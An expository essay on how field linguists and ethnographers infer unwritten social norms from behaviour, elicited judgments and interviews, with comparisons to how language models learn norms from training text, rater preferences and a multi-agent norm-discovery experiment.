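# Inferring Unwritten Norms: What Field Linguists and Ethnographers Teach

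## Unwritten norms and why outsiders struggle to infer them

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behavior in groups and societies, such as how close to stand to a stranger or who eats first at a feast. Few of them are written down. People learn them as they grow up in a group, follow them mostly without thinking, and often cannot say what they are. An outsider has to work them out slowly from what members do and say. Field linguists, who describe a language by working with its speakers, and ethnographers, who describe a way of life by spending long periods among the people who lead it, have developed methods for doing this. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, face a similar task whenever people use them in a setting whose customs nobody has described to them.

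### Norms, regularities and sanctions

A norm is a group's shared standard of acceptable and unacceptable behavior, which the group upholds through its reactions. A regularity is anything people in a group usually do, whether or not anybody expects or enforces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives tooth brushing as an example of a mere regularity, because a person brushes in the morning whether or not the neighbors do. By contrast, hardly anyone would ask for a salary in proportion to education in a workplace where everybody expected seniority to determine pay.

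Norms also differ from personal preferences and from written rules. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, describes a culture in which the law forbids bribing officials and many people privately condemn bribery, yet it is common and tolerated. A visitor could not predict from the law whether a given citizen would pay a bribe. Bicchieri thinks that knowing the citizen's own convictions would probably not be enough either. Informal norms also lack the formal penalties that back written rules, so only other members of the group enforce them.

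A sanction is any reaction that penalizes a violation, from a raised eyebrow or gossip to exclusion. Scholars disagree about whether a norm needs sanctions at all. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a behavior as normative when it is encouraged by a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval that is common among strangers in the society. Bicchieri allows for norms that nobody enforces, since some people comply simply because they accept that others may expect it of them. The two views are closer than they seem, because Leibo and colleagues count any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval as a sanction. The difference still matters to an outsider, for whom a month without a reprimand could mean that there is no norm, or that there is one and nobody broke it.

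### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists often use the word "norm" for both common and approved conduct. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, gave the two senses separate names. The descriptive norm is what most people do, a regularity in the sense above, and the injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people usually do what they approve of.

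To separate them, Cialdini and colleagues studied littering, which Americans widely condemned but still did. In a hospital parking garage, they either cleaned the floor or scattered handbills, cups and cigarette butts on it. They then tucked a handbill under the windshield wiper of every car and watched from hiding what 139 returning visitors did with it. In the littered garage, 41 percent dropped it on the ground, compared with 11 percent in the clean one. In some trials, an accomplice first dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew the visitor's eyes to the floor. In those trials, 54 percent of visitors dropped theirs in the littered garage and 6 percent in the clean one.

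A second experiment, with 358 visitors to an amusement park, varied the number of handbills already lying on a path. On a clean path, 18 percent of visitors littered, compared with 10 percent when one handbill was in view and about 40 percent on the dirtiest paths. The drop with one handbill was not statistically significant, and a recent replication casts doubt on it. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, the replication again found that a clean or dirty setting influenced littering, but also that a single piece of litter could lead people to break the rule.

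The garage result should worry an outsider most. The researchers switched the floor between clean and dirty every two hours. Public disapproval of littering presumably stayed the same, but littering changed almost fourfold. A visitor who inferred the rule from the number of handbills in the dirty garage would have concluded that littering was acceptable there.

### Bicchieri's two expectations

Cialdini's distinction leaves open why a particular person complies. Bicchieri explains compliance by people's beliefs about others. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. *Diagnosing Norms* defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe both that most of the people who matter to them follow it and that most of those people think they ought to follow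 it.

Her 2006 version sets out the conditions more formally. Take a rule R, a population P, and situations of type S in which people's interests partly conflict. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and applies in S.
2. They prefer to follow R in S, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it (and, for some people, may punish them if they do not).

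The second condition concerns what people would prefer if they held certain beliefs, so R can be a norm in P even when nobody follows it. This can happen, for instance, because each person has come to doubt that others still follow it. An observer who looked only at conduct would miss such a norm.

Bicchieri also uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly than Cialdini does. She reserves the term for things people do because they see others doing them, such as wearing fashionable shoes. She calls carrying an umbrella in the rain a custom, because each person would carry one regardless of what others did. Bicchieri says that a custom and a descriptive norm may look identical from the outside, and the difference is whether people would continue if most others stopped.

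### The left-hand door

Suppose a newcomer to a town starts going to a café with two unmarked street doors, side by side. Over the first week, nearly everyone goes in and out by the right-hand door, though now and then somebody uses the left. At least four explanations fit what the newcomer has seen.

| Explanation | Why most people avoid the left-hand door | Who the exceptions are |
|---|---|---|
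| A ban | Regulars think that nobody should use it | Rule-breakers, or people who know no better |
| A ban for some groups only | Regulars think that ordinary customers should not use it | Members of an exempt group, such as staff |
| Habit | People go the way they have always gone, and nobody minds | People with a different habit |
| An awkward door | It sticks, or opens onto a steep step | People who do not mind the trouble |

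Only the two bans are norms. Habit and awkwardness produce regularities, but in those cases a customer who used the left-hand door would offend no one. The explanation can also change over time. Bicchieri notes that customs turn into norms, and norms back into customs. For example, regulars may avoid a door because it sticks, and by the time it is repaired, they may have come to find it rude when someone uses it.

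A second week of watching the entrance would not help much, because all four explanations predict that customers will keep coming in on the right. The difficulty is worst with prohibitions, as Bicchieri explains, because there is nothing to see when people refrain from something, and an observer cannot tell a ban from some other cause without finding out what people believe and expect. Her examples are the rules against staring at passers-by and against touching people one barely knows during a conversation, which newcomers to a country learn by trial and error.

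Even a newcomer who knew that a ban existed would not know what it was. "Use the right-hand door", "keep the left-hand door free for deliveries" and "do not walk past the owner's table" might all rule out the same entrances in the same week. They would forbid different things only on another day or in another part of the room. Norm-inference algorithms can assign probabilities to these competing rules, but the probabilities change only when the evidence fits one rule better than another.

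### Quine's rabbit

The classic statement of the problem concerns words. In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist working without an interpreter among speakers of an unknown language, a situation he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The linguist then asks "gavagai?" on many occasions and notes when the speaker agrees.

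Even if the speaker agrees to "gavagai" exactly when a rabbit is in view, that does not settle the translation. In a passage reproduced in *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine observed that the word might apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, and the speaker would agree on the same occasions. A linguist who settles on the whole animal is assuming that the speaker is "enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits". Practical linguists do make that assumption. According to *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013), Quine did not object to their choosing "rabbit", but held that the choice follows an implicit maxim and has no objective basis.

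Quine's conclusion is stronger than the café example requires. He held that the reference of a word is indeterminate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarizes this as the claim that nothing can ever settle which object a speaker means by "rabbit". On this view, more evidence would not help the linguist, because there is no further fact to find. With the left-hand door there usually is a fact, since the regulars either would mind or would not, but the newcomer has the wrong sort of evidence for finding it out. The café comes close to Quine's case only in situations the rule has never had to cover. If nobody has ever tried to bring a bicycle in by the left-hand door, the regulars may have no view about bicycles, and then an outsider has no correct answer to discover.

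Newcomers do share the linguist's assumption that the unfamiliar works like what they already know. The linguist fills the gap in the evidence with the habits of English, and a newcomer from a town where side doors are for staff will tend to assume that a side door elsewhere is too.

### Goodenough's test

If many descriptions fit the same behavior, an ethnographer needs a way to tell when one is good enough. The anthropologist Ward Goodenough proposed a practical standard. Howard (1963) reports in *Land, Activity Systems, and Decision-making Models in Rotuma* that Goodenough, in his 1951 monograph on Truk, in the Pacific, wanted an ethnography to give readers a basis for learning to take part in a way of life, as a grammar does for a language. Goodenough later described this as what a person must know to act appropriately in given circumstances. By this standard, a description is good enough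 if a stranger could use it to behave acceptably.

Howard's example from Rotuma, an island on the western edge of Polynesia, shows that knowing how people agree something should be done may not be enough to predict what they do. A family prepares a feast for a child who has come home from a long holiday. Howard was confident that virtually all Rotumans would agree on how to do it: the man bakes a pig in an earth oven, the woman cooks whatever does not go into the oven, and the child does no work, eats first and gets the pig's head. A stranger who followed this version would meet with approval, but Howard left open whether Rotuman families follow it themselves. To predict what they do, he wrote, an investigator would have to watch a number of such feasts and work out the principles from those.

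In *Thick Description*, Clifford Geertz borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys each rapidly contract the right eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend, and no camera could record the difference. Geertz thinks the ethnographer's job is to tell winks from twitches. He doubts that rules for passing as a native would do this, because they might produce the same results as the members' thinking by different means.

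The café example partly supports Geertz. A stranger who knows only "use the right-hand door" will behave acceptably on any ordinary day, whichever of the four explanations is true. The stranger runs into trouble when the right-hand door jams, when they take a job there and perhaps join an exempt group, or when a friend walks in on the left and they have to decide whether to say something. But people can act appropriately or inappropriately in these situations too. Goodenough's test is therefore fairly demanding if the description has to cover them, though weak if it only has to cover ordinary days.

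### How a language model comes by a norm

A language model can pick up norms from its training text, human feedback and evidence it encounters during use. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of human writing. Much of that writing contains descriptions of what people do or complaints about what they should not have done, and the model absorbs a good deal of it. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that AI safety researchers posed in 2016, in which a cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone. Specifying such common-sense limits one by one looked very hard. A language model has already learned that the phone is more likely than the wrapper to belong to somebody.

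Next, people give feedback by comparing or rating the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. During use, the model can also use evidence from the user's instructions, earlier messages and the reactions of other participants, without any change to what it learned in training.

Training text and feedback give a model norms in advance, which it can later recall. Discovering an unknown norm is a different task. The training text may well have included the rule that café customers should wait their turn at the counter, but it included nothing about this particular door. A correct answer about a familiar custom is therefore poor evidence that the model could have worked the custom out.

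In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) aimed to test discovery alone. They use the term normative competence for the ability to learn through interaction which norms a group enforces, and to act on them. To rule out recall, they made up rules unlikely to appear in training data, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and tested 48 rules in all. A newcomer model then joined a group of AI agents that already followed one of the rules while discussing difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning if the newcomer followed the rule too, and otherwise answered "No response."

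A newcomer that had a record of its last ten debates but no separate component for inferring norms got fewer than 30 percent of the exam questions right. Even a frontier model largely failed to follow the hidden rule under these conditions. Components designed to infer the rule, or to edit the newcomer's messages to match the group's, helped considerably, but results still varied widely with the type of rule.

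Like most everyday sanctions, the refusals came without an explanation. "No response" showed that something was wrong but not what it was. A customer who comes in by the left-hand door and gets a cold look is in much the same position, since the look could be about the door, the dripping umbrella or the café closing in five minutes.

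## Asking for judgments on particular cases

The café customer who got a cold look could ask a regular about particular cases. "Would anyone mind if I came in on the left with a dry umbrella?" "What if I were delivering bread?" Each question changes one detail, so if the answer changes, that detail probably matters. Field linguists use a similar method, called elicitation, in which they present prepared sentences or situations to a speaker (usually known as a consultant) and note the response.

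Bohnemeyer (2011), in *A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation in the field and elsewhere*, divides elicitation into a stimulus, a task and a response. A recording of ordinary conversation contains only responses, because nobody set the speakers a task. A linguist who supplies the stimulus and the task can ask about a case that might not come up in conversation for years, but the answer depends on how the speaker understood the question. In Yucatec Maya, Bohnemeyer described a man called Pedro who was interrupted while singing, and asked whether Pedro had sung. English speakers would probably say yes. Most of the Maya consultants said no, because the verb normally means singing a whole song. Bohnemeyer therefore counts a response as data only after finding out how the speaker understood the stimulus and the task, and what the speaker meant by the answer.

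### Translation tasks and judgment tasks

In a translation task, the linguist describes a situation, gives a sentence in a language both people know, and asks how to say it in the consultant's language. Sardinha (2022), in *The perils of combining translation tasks and judgment tasks*, reports sessions on Kwak'wala, a language of coastal British Columbia. In one session, Sardinha described Simon playing outside with a ball and asked how to say "He kicked at the ball, but he missed it." The situation matters because a sentence on its own is often ambiguous. Erlewine (2016), in *Elicitation*, a teaching handout, points out that "Mary washed her car" could refer to Mary's own car or a sick friend's.

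A translation is good evidence that speakers can say something, but it doesn't show what they would refuse to say. To find that out, linguists use a judgment task, in which they describe a situation, say a sentence in the consultant's language and ask whether it fits. In one of Sardinha's situations, Mabel's father was about to have heart surgery, and Sardinha offered a sentence meant to say that Mabel was worried about him. The consultant repeated the end of the sentence with a different marker before "father", without rejecting the original outright. When Sardinha asked about the original marker, the consultant explained that it would mean Mabel was afraid of her father.

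The wording of the task can affect judgments as much as the sentence being judged. *Using Matching Tasks in Semantic Fieldwork* (Abramovitz and Močnik 2023) describes work with speakers of Koryak, in the Russian Far East, who seemed uncomfortable judging sentences against described situations. The linguists instead asked whether a Koryak sentence could express the same thought as a given Russian sentence in that situation, and they got consistent answers, including refusals. When they asked about the same "meaning" rather than the same "thought", speakers tended to translate word for word.

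### Grammaticality, truth and felicity

A speaker may reject a sentence because it is ungrammatical, false or unsuited to the situation. "Cookies the ate Jane" is ungrammatical in any situation. "Jane ate the cookies" is grammatical, but false if she didn't eat them. In a felicity judgment, the speaker decides whether an utterance fits a described situation, and even a grammatical, true sentence may not fit.

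Matthewson (2022), in *Semantic fieldwork*, gives two English examples. In the first, a new colleague asks a woman with exactly three children how many she has, and she answers "I have two." Strictly speaking, anyone who has three children has two, but the answer is misleading. In the second, a newborn smiles for the first time and his father says "He smiled again!" The baby did smile, but "again" presupposes an earlier smile.

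These differences disappear if consultants can answer only yes or no. For truth judgments, *Semantic elicitation in the field* (Pasquereau 2022) offers three answers: true, a lie, and not a lie but could be more specific. Consultants then explain their choice. The mother's "I have two" would presumably get the third answer, whereas a yes-or-no question would force a consultant to either call it false or let it pass.

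Judgments about appropriate conduct are closest to felicity judgments. Saying "Hi, mate" to a judge in court is grammatical and states nothing false, so asking about grammar or truth would not reveal what is wrong with it.

### A polite particle in four contexts

Suppose speakers of some language often end a sentence with the word "ta". A linguist has heard young people say it to older strangers, but not to younger friends. It might mark the hearer's age, or that the speaker does not know the hearer well. The linguist cannot tell which from these notes, because all the older hearers were also strangers.

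The linguist therefore describes four hearers, keeping the speaker, the place and the message the same, and asks whether "The boat has left, ta" would be a suitable thing to say to each one. The table shows the answers that four possible rules predict.

| Hearer | "Ta" marks age | "Ta" marks unfamiliarity | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older stranger | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
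| Older friend | Fits | Odd | Fits | Odd |
| Younger stranger | Odd | Fits | Fits | Odd |
| Younger friend | Odd | Odd | Odd | Odd |

All four rules agree about the older stranger and the younger friend, so those cases are useful for checking that the consultant has understood the task. Only the older friend and the younger stranger can distinguish between the rules. If "ta" fits the older friend and sounds odd with the younger stranger, the evidence favors the age rule.

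So far, the answers show only where "ta" is allowed. To learn where it is required, the linguist has to repeat all four cases without it. If "The boat has left" sounds rude when said to an older friend, "ta" is obligatory there, and if both versions are fine, it is optional. Asking what is wrong with a rejected sentence also helps. Leaving "ta" out might give offense, which people would be more likely to penalize than adding it for a younger friend, which might only sound like a joke.

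All eight sentences are true if the boat has left, so a consultant who thinks the question is about truth will accept them all, and "ta" will seem to have no restrictions.

Even a clear pattern could have another cause. Perhaps the older friend in the description was a retired teacher, and "ta" marks rank. Erlewine advises repeating a test with different words, since a consultant may dislike a sentence for reasons unrelated to the construction. Here the linguist would also change the people in the description.

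### Elicitation or natural speech

Some linguists would study "ta" only in texts and conversation. Matthewson quotes Alexandra Aikhenvald, who argued in 2018 that elicitation tends to produce unnatural results and that linguists who start from a theory risk imposing their own language on others. Aikhenvald also cites R. M. W. Dixon's view that grammatical elicitation "should play no role whatsoever in linguistic fieldwork."

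The worry about imposing categories applies to the table above. The linguist tested age and familiarity because they seemed likely to matter. If "ta" marks members of the speaker's mother's clan, testing the four contexts won't reveal it. A linguist who had never thought of clans would be more likely to get the idea from listening to unplanned talk.

Matthewson replied to this kind of objection in a 2004 article on method and again in 2022. Recordings contain what people happened to say, so they cannot by themselves show what people would reject. Her example is evidentials, which mark how a speaker knows something, such as by seeing it or hearing about it. To find out whether speakers can attach one to a noun, a linguist can make up a sentence that does this, describe a situation that suits it and ask speakers to judge it. A linguist who works only from recordings has to wait for an example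 and, if none turns up, cannot tell whether the combination is impossible or just rare.

Waiting for a rare pattern to appear could take a long time. Suppose speakers use a pattern once in 10,000 sentences on average, and each use is independent of the others. A collection of 10,000 sentences then has about a 37 percent chance of containing no example. With 30,000 sentences, all of which somebody must transcribe and translate, the chance is still about 5 percent.

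Linguists argued over the same point in *spectrograms in linguistic description and for language comparison*, a 2022 mailing-list discussion. Randy LaPolla suggested using no negative evidence at all and called grammaticality a prescriptive idea. Marianne Mithun answered that speakers do have clear judgments about some things, and that the difficulty is working out which. A linguist who studies Tuparí, a language of Brazil, prioritized texts, conversations and chat messages but still needed judgments to interpret them. For norms too, it seems best to look in natural speech for distinctions that might matter, then test them with questions about constructed cases.

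A monolingual fieldworker learns the community's language and uses it for everything, without an interpreter or a shared second language. This method can still include elicitation, though people often confuse it with working without elicitation. Quine's linguist worked monolingually, and asking "gavagai?" to see whether the speaker agrees is a simple judgment task. According to *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork*, few linguists use the method, though its modern supporters argue strongly for it.

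AnderBois and Henderson (2013), in *Linguistically establishing discourse context*, give reasons for and against describing situations in the language under study. Henderson worked in Guatemala with a Kaqchikel speaker who disliked using Spanish. When a linguist greeted her in Spanish, she turned her shoulder to him and carried on in Kaqchikel, so Spanish would have been a poor choice for working with her. But Henderson, who speaks Kaqchikel well as a second language, did not trust his grasp of its definite article enough to write descriptions that depended on it. Pictures also need interpretation. Bohnemeyer mentions a picture that Westerners see as a galloping horse but Arrernte children in central Australia saw as a dead horse lying in the dirt.

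Other critics want elicitation to be more like a psychology experiment, with many participants who do not know the hypothesis and many sentences in random order. Matthewson thinks fieldworkers should borrow some of these precautions, and Pasquereau already randomizes the order and mixes several topics in a session. But large samples are often impossible. St'át'imcets, one of the languages Matthewson studies, had about 98 fluent speakers in 2018.

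### When the task implies that the speaker is wrong

Fieldworkers can quickly combine the two tasks by asking for a translation, changing one thing in the translated sentence, and asking whether the new version also fits. Erlewine's handout recommends this method. Sardinha used it in 2016 to study two markers that Kwak'wala speakers put on the object of a verb, and found that it misled two of four consultants.

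All four had worked with Sardinha for at least five years and were used to both tasks. Two accepted some of the altered sentences and rejected others, in line with how they spoke. The other two accepted nearly all of the altered sentences, including one marker with the verb for "afraid", a combination Sardinha had never heard either of them use spontaneously.

One of these two consultants changed her answers over a single session. Early on, she rejected an altered sentence but added that other people might differ. Later she thought Sardinha's version would be better for teaching. Eventually she called an altered sentence the proper one and said of her own, "I always forget a little something." The other preferred one marker because she felt she overused its alternative.

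Sardinha's explanation is that consultants took the procedure itself as criticism. Whichever marker a consultant chose, the next question used the other one. Sardinha knew this was how the task worked, but a consultant could easily conclude that her own sentences were wrong, especially since she knew Sardinha also worked with other speakers. Some of Sardinha's wording may have made this worse. She had told one consultant that she would mark a sentence "not good" if the consultant would not say it, and had called the consultant the expert.

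The consultants' remarks support this account, but Sardinha did not test it experimentally, and it does not explain why the other two were unaffected. She suggests that low confidence or worry about passing mistakes on to learners may make some people more vulnerable. As a precaution, she proposes telling consultants beforehand that she will alter whatever they say and does not know whether the result is right. She did not try this with the two affected consultants, but stopped using the combined task with them. She recommends doing translations and judgments in separate sessions when there is time, although this takes almost twice as long.

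A newcomer who asks about customs can make the same mistake. If they respond to every answer with "but could you also do it the other way?", they may soon hear that the other way is better. A consultant may also agree out of politeness, so Erlewine prefers "would you ever say" to "can I say".

### Explanations as clues

Speakers may also reject an acceptable sentence. Pasquereau wanted to know whether speakers of Seri, a language of northwestern Mexico, could say "Maria wrote a letter" with a verb form that normally marks repeated action. Two of the first five consultants accepted the sentence and three rejected it. One of the three explained that the form was plural and therefore required several letters. During a car journey, Pasquereau repeatedly suggested other situations, but the consultant still rejected the sentence.

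One evening, Pasquereau presented the sentence to several speakers together. After some thought, one of them suggested that Maria might have written a very long letter in several stages. The consultant from the car journey let out a long "Aaah" and agreed that the sentence was possible after all. In later sessions, other speakers accepted it too.

The consultant's explanation was wrong as a rule of Seri, but it showed that the form had something to do with number. The long letter showed that this could be the number of occasions rather than letters. Linguists therefore treat explanations as clues. In Erlewine's view, a consultant should answer questions about the language and leave the linguist to think up situations and analyze the answers. In her 2004 article, Matthewson also treats translations as clues rather than results.

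Pasquereau's persistence might have done harm in the Kwak'wala sessions, where two consultants already doubted themselves. Pasquereau began to challenge Seri speakers only after noticing that they teased one another and readily disputed one another's answers. An outsider needs to know some of a community's norms before choosing how to ask about the rest.

### Speakers who deny what they say

Sometimes a speaker understands the question, answers confidently and is still wrong. Many people in Philadelphia use "anymore" in positive sentences to mean "nowadays", as in "Cars are sure expensive anymore." In *When Intuitions Fail*, Labov (1996) reports that he and his colleagues identified 12 speakers who used the construction freely but rejected it in answer to every kind of direct question. One of them, a builder, was so convincing that Labov believed him. Two weeks later, somebody overheard him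 ask a plumber, "Do you know what's a lousy show anymore?" Another speaker said that she had never heard the expression, although she had used it earlier in the same interview.

Labov found no sign that Philadelphians looked down on this use of "anymore", and could not explain why they failed to recognize it. In other cases, a more prestigious way of speaking seems to interfere with people's judgments. In African American Vernacular English, "She BIN married", with heavy stress on BIN, means that she married long ago and is still married. In an earlier survey in West Philadelphia, Black adults gave answers of this kind about 85 percent of the time. When Labov's students asked mostly university students in 1984, Black respondents chose that meaning far less often. White respondents with many Black friends or schoolmates did better, choosing it significantly more often than the Black respondents.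 Labov's explanation is that contact with general American English had overlaid the Black students' own intuitions, while the white students were reporting what they had heard others say.

Labov still considers judgments reliable for the great majority of sentences that linguists cite, but it troubles him that nobody can predict all the exceptions. Linguists also cannot do without judgments, because many of the forms they study are too rare in recorded speech, as *When Intuitions Don't Fail*, a later study of Scots, points out.

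One way around the problem is to have people interpret a sentence without thinking about whether it is correct. In an experiment that Labov describes, listeners heard about a mailman and an old lady struggling over some money while a policewoman and a big strong man stood nearby. Some were asked "Which one would you want to help?", which can mean "Which one would you like to give help to?" or "Which one would you like to do the helping?" Of 39 listeners, 32 took it to be about who should do the helping. When the question had "wanna" instead of "want to", only 27 of 77 did.

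Labov thinks a description should follow usage where usage is more consistent than judgments. That principle needs care when applied to norms of conduct. Most of the visitors who dropped handbills in the parking garage that Cialdini and colleagues studied would probably have said that littering was wrong. That answer would have been a good guide to the norm, even though it didn't match their behavior.

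### Raters who choose between two answers

Developers of language models collect judgments on a much larger scale. In preference-based training, a rater typically sees a prompt and two possible answers and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices, and these scores then guide the language model's further training. Developers commonly use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

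P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and r(x, A) is the score of answer A. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that raters will choose A about 73 percent of the time if A is one point ahead, and about 88 percent if A is two points ahead.

The task resembles a felicity judgment in that someone considers a piece of language in context and gives a verdict. But the verdict only ranks one answer against the other. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so one answer is preferred even if both are rude. Labov noticed a similar drawback in asking people which of two sentences they like better. Such questions often produce more agreement than questions about single sentences, but they suggest that both sentences are possible.

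Raters also tend to have less context than a linguist's consultant. They usually see the conversation and the developer's guidelines, but often not who the user is, where the user lives or what the answer is for. Suppose raters had to choose between "The boat has left, ta" and "The boat has left" without knowing who the hearer was. Each rater imagines one of the four hearers and chooses correctly for that hearer, and each hearer is imagined equally often. Half the raters will then choose the version with "ta", whether it marks age or unfamiliarity. The formula gives the two sentences equal scores in both cases, so collecting more choices would not show which rule is right. One careful consultant who knew the four contexts could tell the two rules apart.

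Research suggests that missing context affects the results of real comparisons. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied questions such as "What book should I read next?", where a good answer depends on who is asking. Giving evaluators details about the user's situation and needs sometimes reversed which of two models came out ahead, and it made evaluators rely less on superficial features such as style. The experiment evaluated finished models, but raters whose choices are used in training lack the same context.

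In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced disagreements among raters to unclear requests, differences over style and over when a model should refuse, and mistakes. They concluded that most of the disagreement was not random error. But standard reward models did not distinguish a unanimous choice from one that only a majority favored.

The formula helps explain why. If 70 percent of choices favor A, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.85 points, whether every rater slightly prefers A or 70 percent always choose A and 30 percent always choose B. In the second case, the two groups may be following different norms or may have imagined different users. A linguist could ask them which, but the training data often record only the choice.

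## Asking people to state the rule

A researcher who suspects that raters follow different norms could ask them to state those norms. A stated rule covers many cases at once, including some the researcher would never have thought to test. But it can be wrong, like the Seri consultant's explanation that a verb form required several letters, or it can differ from what people enforce, as the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski found in the Trobriand Islands. How useful the answer is depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

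### Finding the questions that members ask

Fieldworkers once carried lists of questions from manuals such as the British *Notes and Queries on Anthropology*. In 1964 the American anthropologist Charles Frake played on that title in his paper "Notes on Queries in Ethnography". Frake argued that an ethnographer should find out which questions members of the community ask one another and which replies they accept. Two other anthropologists, Mary Black and Duane Metzger, suggested getting informants to supply the questions, for instance by asking "What is a question to which the answer is …?"

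Frake's best-known example comes from the Subanun, who farm in the mountains of western Mindanao in the Philippines. In "How to Ask for a Drink in Subanun", also from 1964, Frake imagines a stranger who wants some of the rice beer that Subanun drink through straws from a large jar. The stranger could learn to ask grammatically, and might be praised for it, but probably would not get a drink.

What people say depends on the stage of the gathering. At first, the provider invites someone to drink, and that person asks the others for permission before starting. Whom the drinker addresses, in what order and by what terms, shows the drinker's social relationship to each of them. Talk then turns to the beer. As the drinking continues, those who remain move on to gossip and then to serious business, including legal disputes, and a good session may end in songs and verse. Someone who talks well while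 drinking can win a case or gain influence, so Frake concluded that a stranger who had learned how to ask for a drink had also learned how to get ahead socially.

An ethnographer with a prepared question about drinking customs might have learned about straws and jars and missed the lawsuits.

### Spradley's three kinds of question

In *The Ethnographic Interview* (1979), James Spradley turned this approach into a procedure that students could learn. Salt Lake Community College's open textbook *Ethnographic Interviewing* focuses on three of his more than thirty types of question. One of these, the descriptive question, gets informants to talk at length in their own words. For example, *Forming and Asking Interview Questions*, a handout for people studying worship, suggests asking churchgoers what they do to prepare for a service.

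Structural questions ask what belongs to a category the informant has mentioned. In an example from Salt Lake Community College's *Structural Questions*, an interviewer learns that the "party members" in a game include healers, rogues, damage dealers and tanks. Contrast questions ask how the members of a category differ.

Suppose the newcomer to the café with two doors asks a regular to describe an ordinary morning, and the regular mentions "house people". The newcomer asks what kinds of house people there are, and the regular lists the owner's relatives, the baker's driver and two men who play chess at the back. When the newcomer asks how the chess players differ from other regulars, the regular says, "Well, they come in on the left." The newcomer now has evidence of an exempt group, which would have been very hard to recognize from the street because nothing visible connects a driver with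 two chess players.

Open questions do better than judgments on prepared cases at revealing distinctions the linguist hadn't considered. If a linguist who has thought only of age and familiarity asks what kinds of people one says the particle "ta" to, a speaker might mention the mother's clan at once. But structural questions like this one invite tidy lists. An informant who has never divided house people into kinds may invent some because the interviewer asked for them.

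### When asking breaks a rule

Spradley's questions all assume that asking is an acceptable way to learn. The anthropologist Charles Briggs challenged this assumption in *Learning How to Ask* (1986), which analyzes his own "communicative blunders" in interviews with Spanish speakers in Córdova, a mountain community of about 700 people in northern New Mexico. In an interview, one person chooses the topics and the other answers. Not every community has conversations of that kind, and one that does may not let a young visitor choose the topics.

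In Córdova, elders largely controlled serious talk about the past. Young people were expected to listen and show that they understood before taking a larger part in it. Briggs, then a young man, began by asking elders direct questions, and some of the replies told him almost nothing. An interviewer who took such replies at face value would have concluded that the elders did not know or did not care.

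Growing up in the same state had not prepared Briggs for this. He told Eckert and Coussios (2024) that he grew up in a predominantly Latinx neighborhood of Albuquerque and came to study interviewing by accident.

In an article with the same main title as the book, Briggs argued that interviews succeed to the extent that they fit a community's own norms for talk. *Looking for rapport in the metacommunicative features* lists the four phases of his remedy: learn how to ask, design a suitable method, reflect on the interview while conducting it, and analyze it. The analysis begins with the structure of the whole conversation before turning to single remarks. A reply such as "Who knows?" may be an honest answer, or it may be a polite refusal to answer a question that the interviewer was not entitled to ask.

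Briggs's argument seems to create a circular problem, because outsiders need to know some norms to ask about norms. They can learn those first norms by spending time listening before they ask. A question that gets no useful answer is also evidence, since it suggests a norm about who may ask what.

### A "yes" that does not mean agreement

An interviewer can tell from an evasive reply that something is wrong, but not from a polite "yes". The linguist Diana Eades recorded everyday conversations among Aboriginal families in south-east Queensland. She recalls in QLS Proctor's *In conversation with Dr Diana Eades* (2026) that the families mostly spoke English but used it in ways that did not match mainstream norms. Many Aboriginal people consider direct questions rude. According to the Queensland Government's *Aboriginal English in the Courts*, a handbook based on Eades's work, people who want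 detailed or personal information usually offer some of their own, hint at what they want to know, and wait.

*Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use* (Eades, 2016) defines gratuitous concurrence as saying "yes" to a question whether or not one agrees with it or even understands it. Eades, quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commission Submission on Common Difficulties Facing Aboriginal Witnesses* (2012), explains that such a "yes" often means that the speaker wants to be obliging and hopes things will work out. It can also express resignation. Gratuitous concurrence is especially common when the questioner has authority and asks a string of yes-or-no questions, as police officers and barristers do.

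In an example from the Queensland Government handbook, a questioner tells someone that they do not have to answer anything. The person says yes when asked whether they understand, whether they have to tell the story, whether the questioner is making them tell it, and whether they are telling it because they want to. Each answer would look normal on its own. The handbook warns that a further question, such as "Do you understand the questions I have asked you?", is likely to get another "yes".

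A small calculation shows how little such an answer may be worth. Suppose an interviewer thinks it equally likely that an informant accepts or rejects a statement. An informant who accepts it always says "yes", and one who rejects it says "yes" anyway with probability g. After hearing "yes", the interviewer should believe that the informant accepts the statement with probability

P(accepts | "yes") = 1 / (1 + g)

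If g is 0.1, this is 91 percent. If g is 0.8, it is only 56 percent, hardly better than before. A "no" would still be strong evidence, because the informant would have to contradict the questioner to say it. Repeating the question doesn't help much if the same wish to be agreeable produces every answer. Asking the opposite question can expose the problem, since two contradictory answers can't both be sincere, but it doesn't show which answer to believe.

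The handbook recommends asking people to explain in their own words, or making a tentative statement and then leaving a long silence. The newcomer at the café might say, "I think maybe some people use the other door", and wait.

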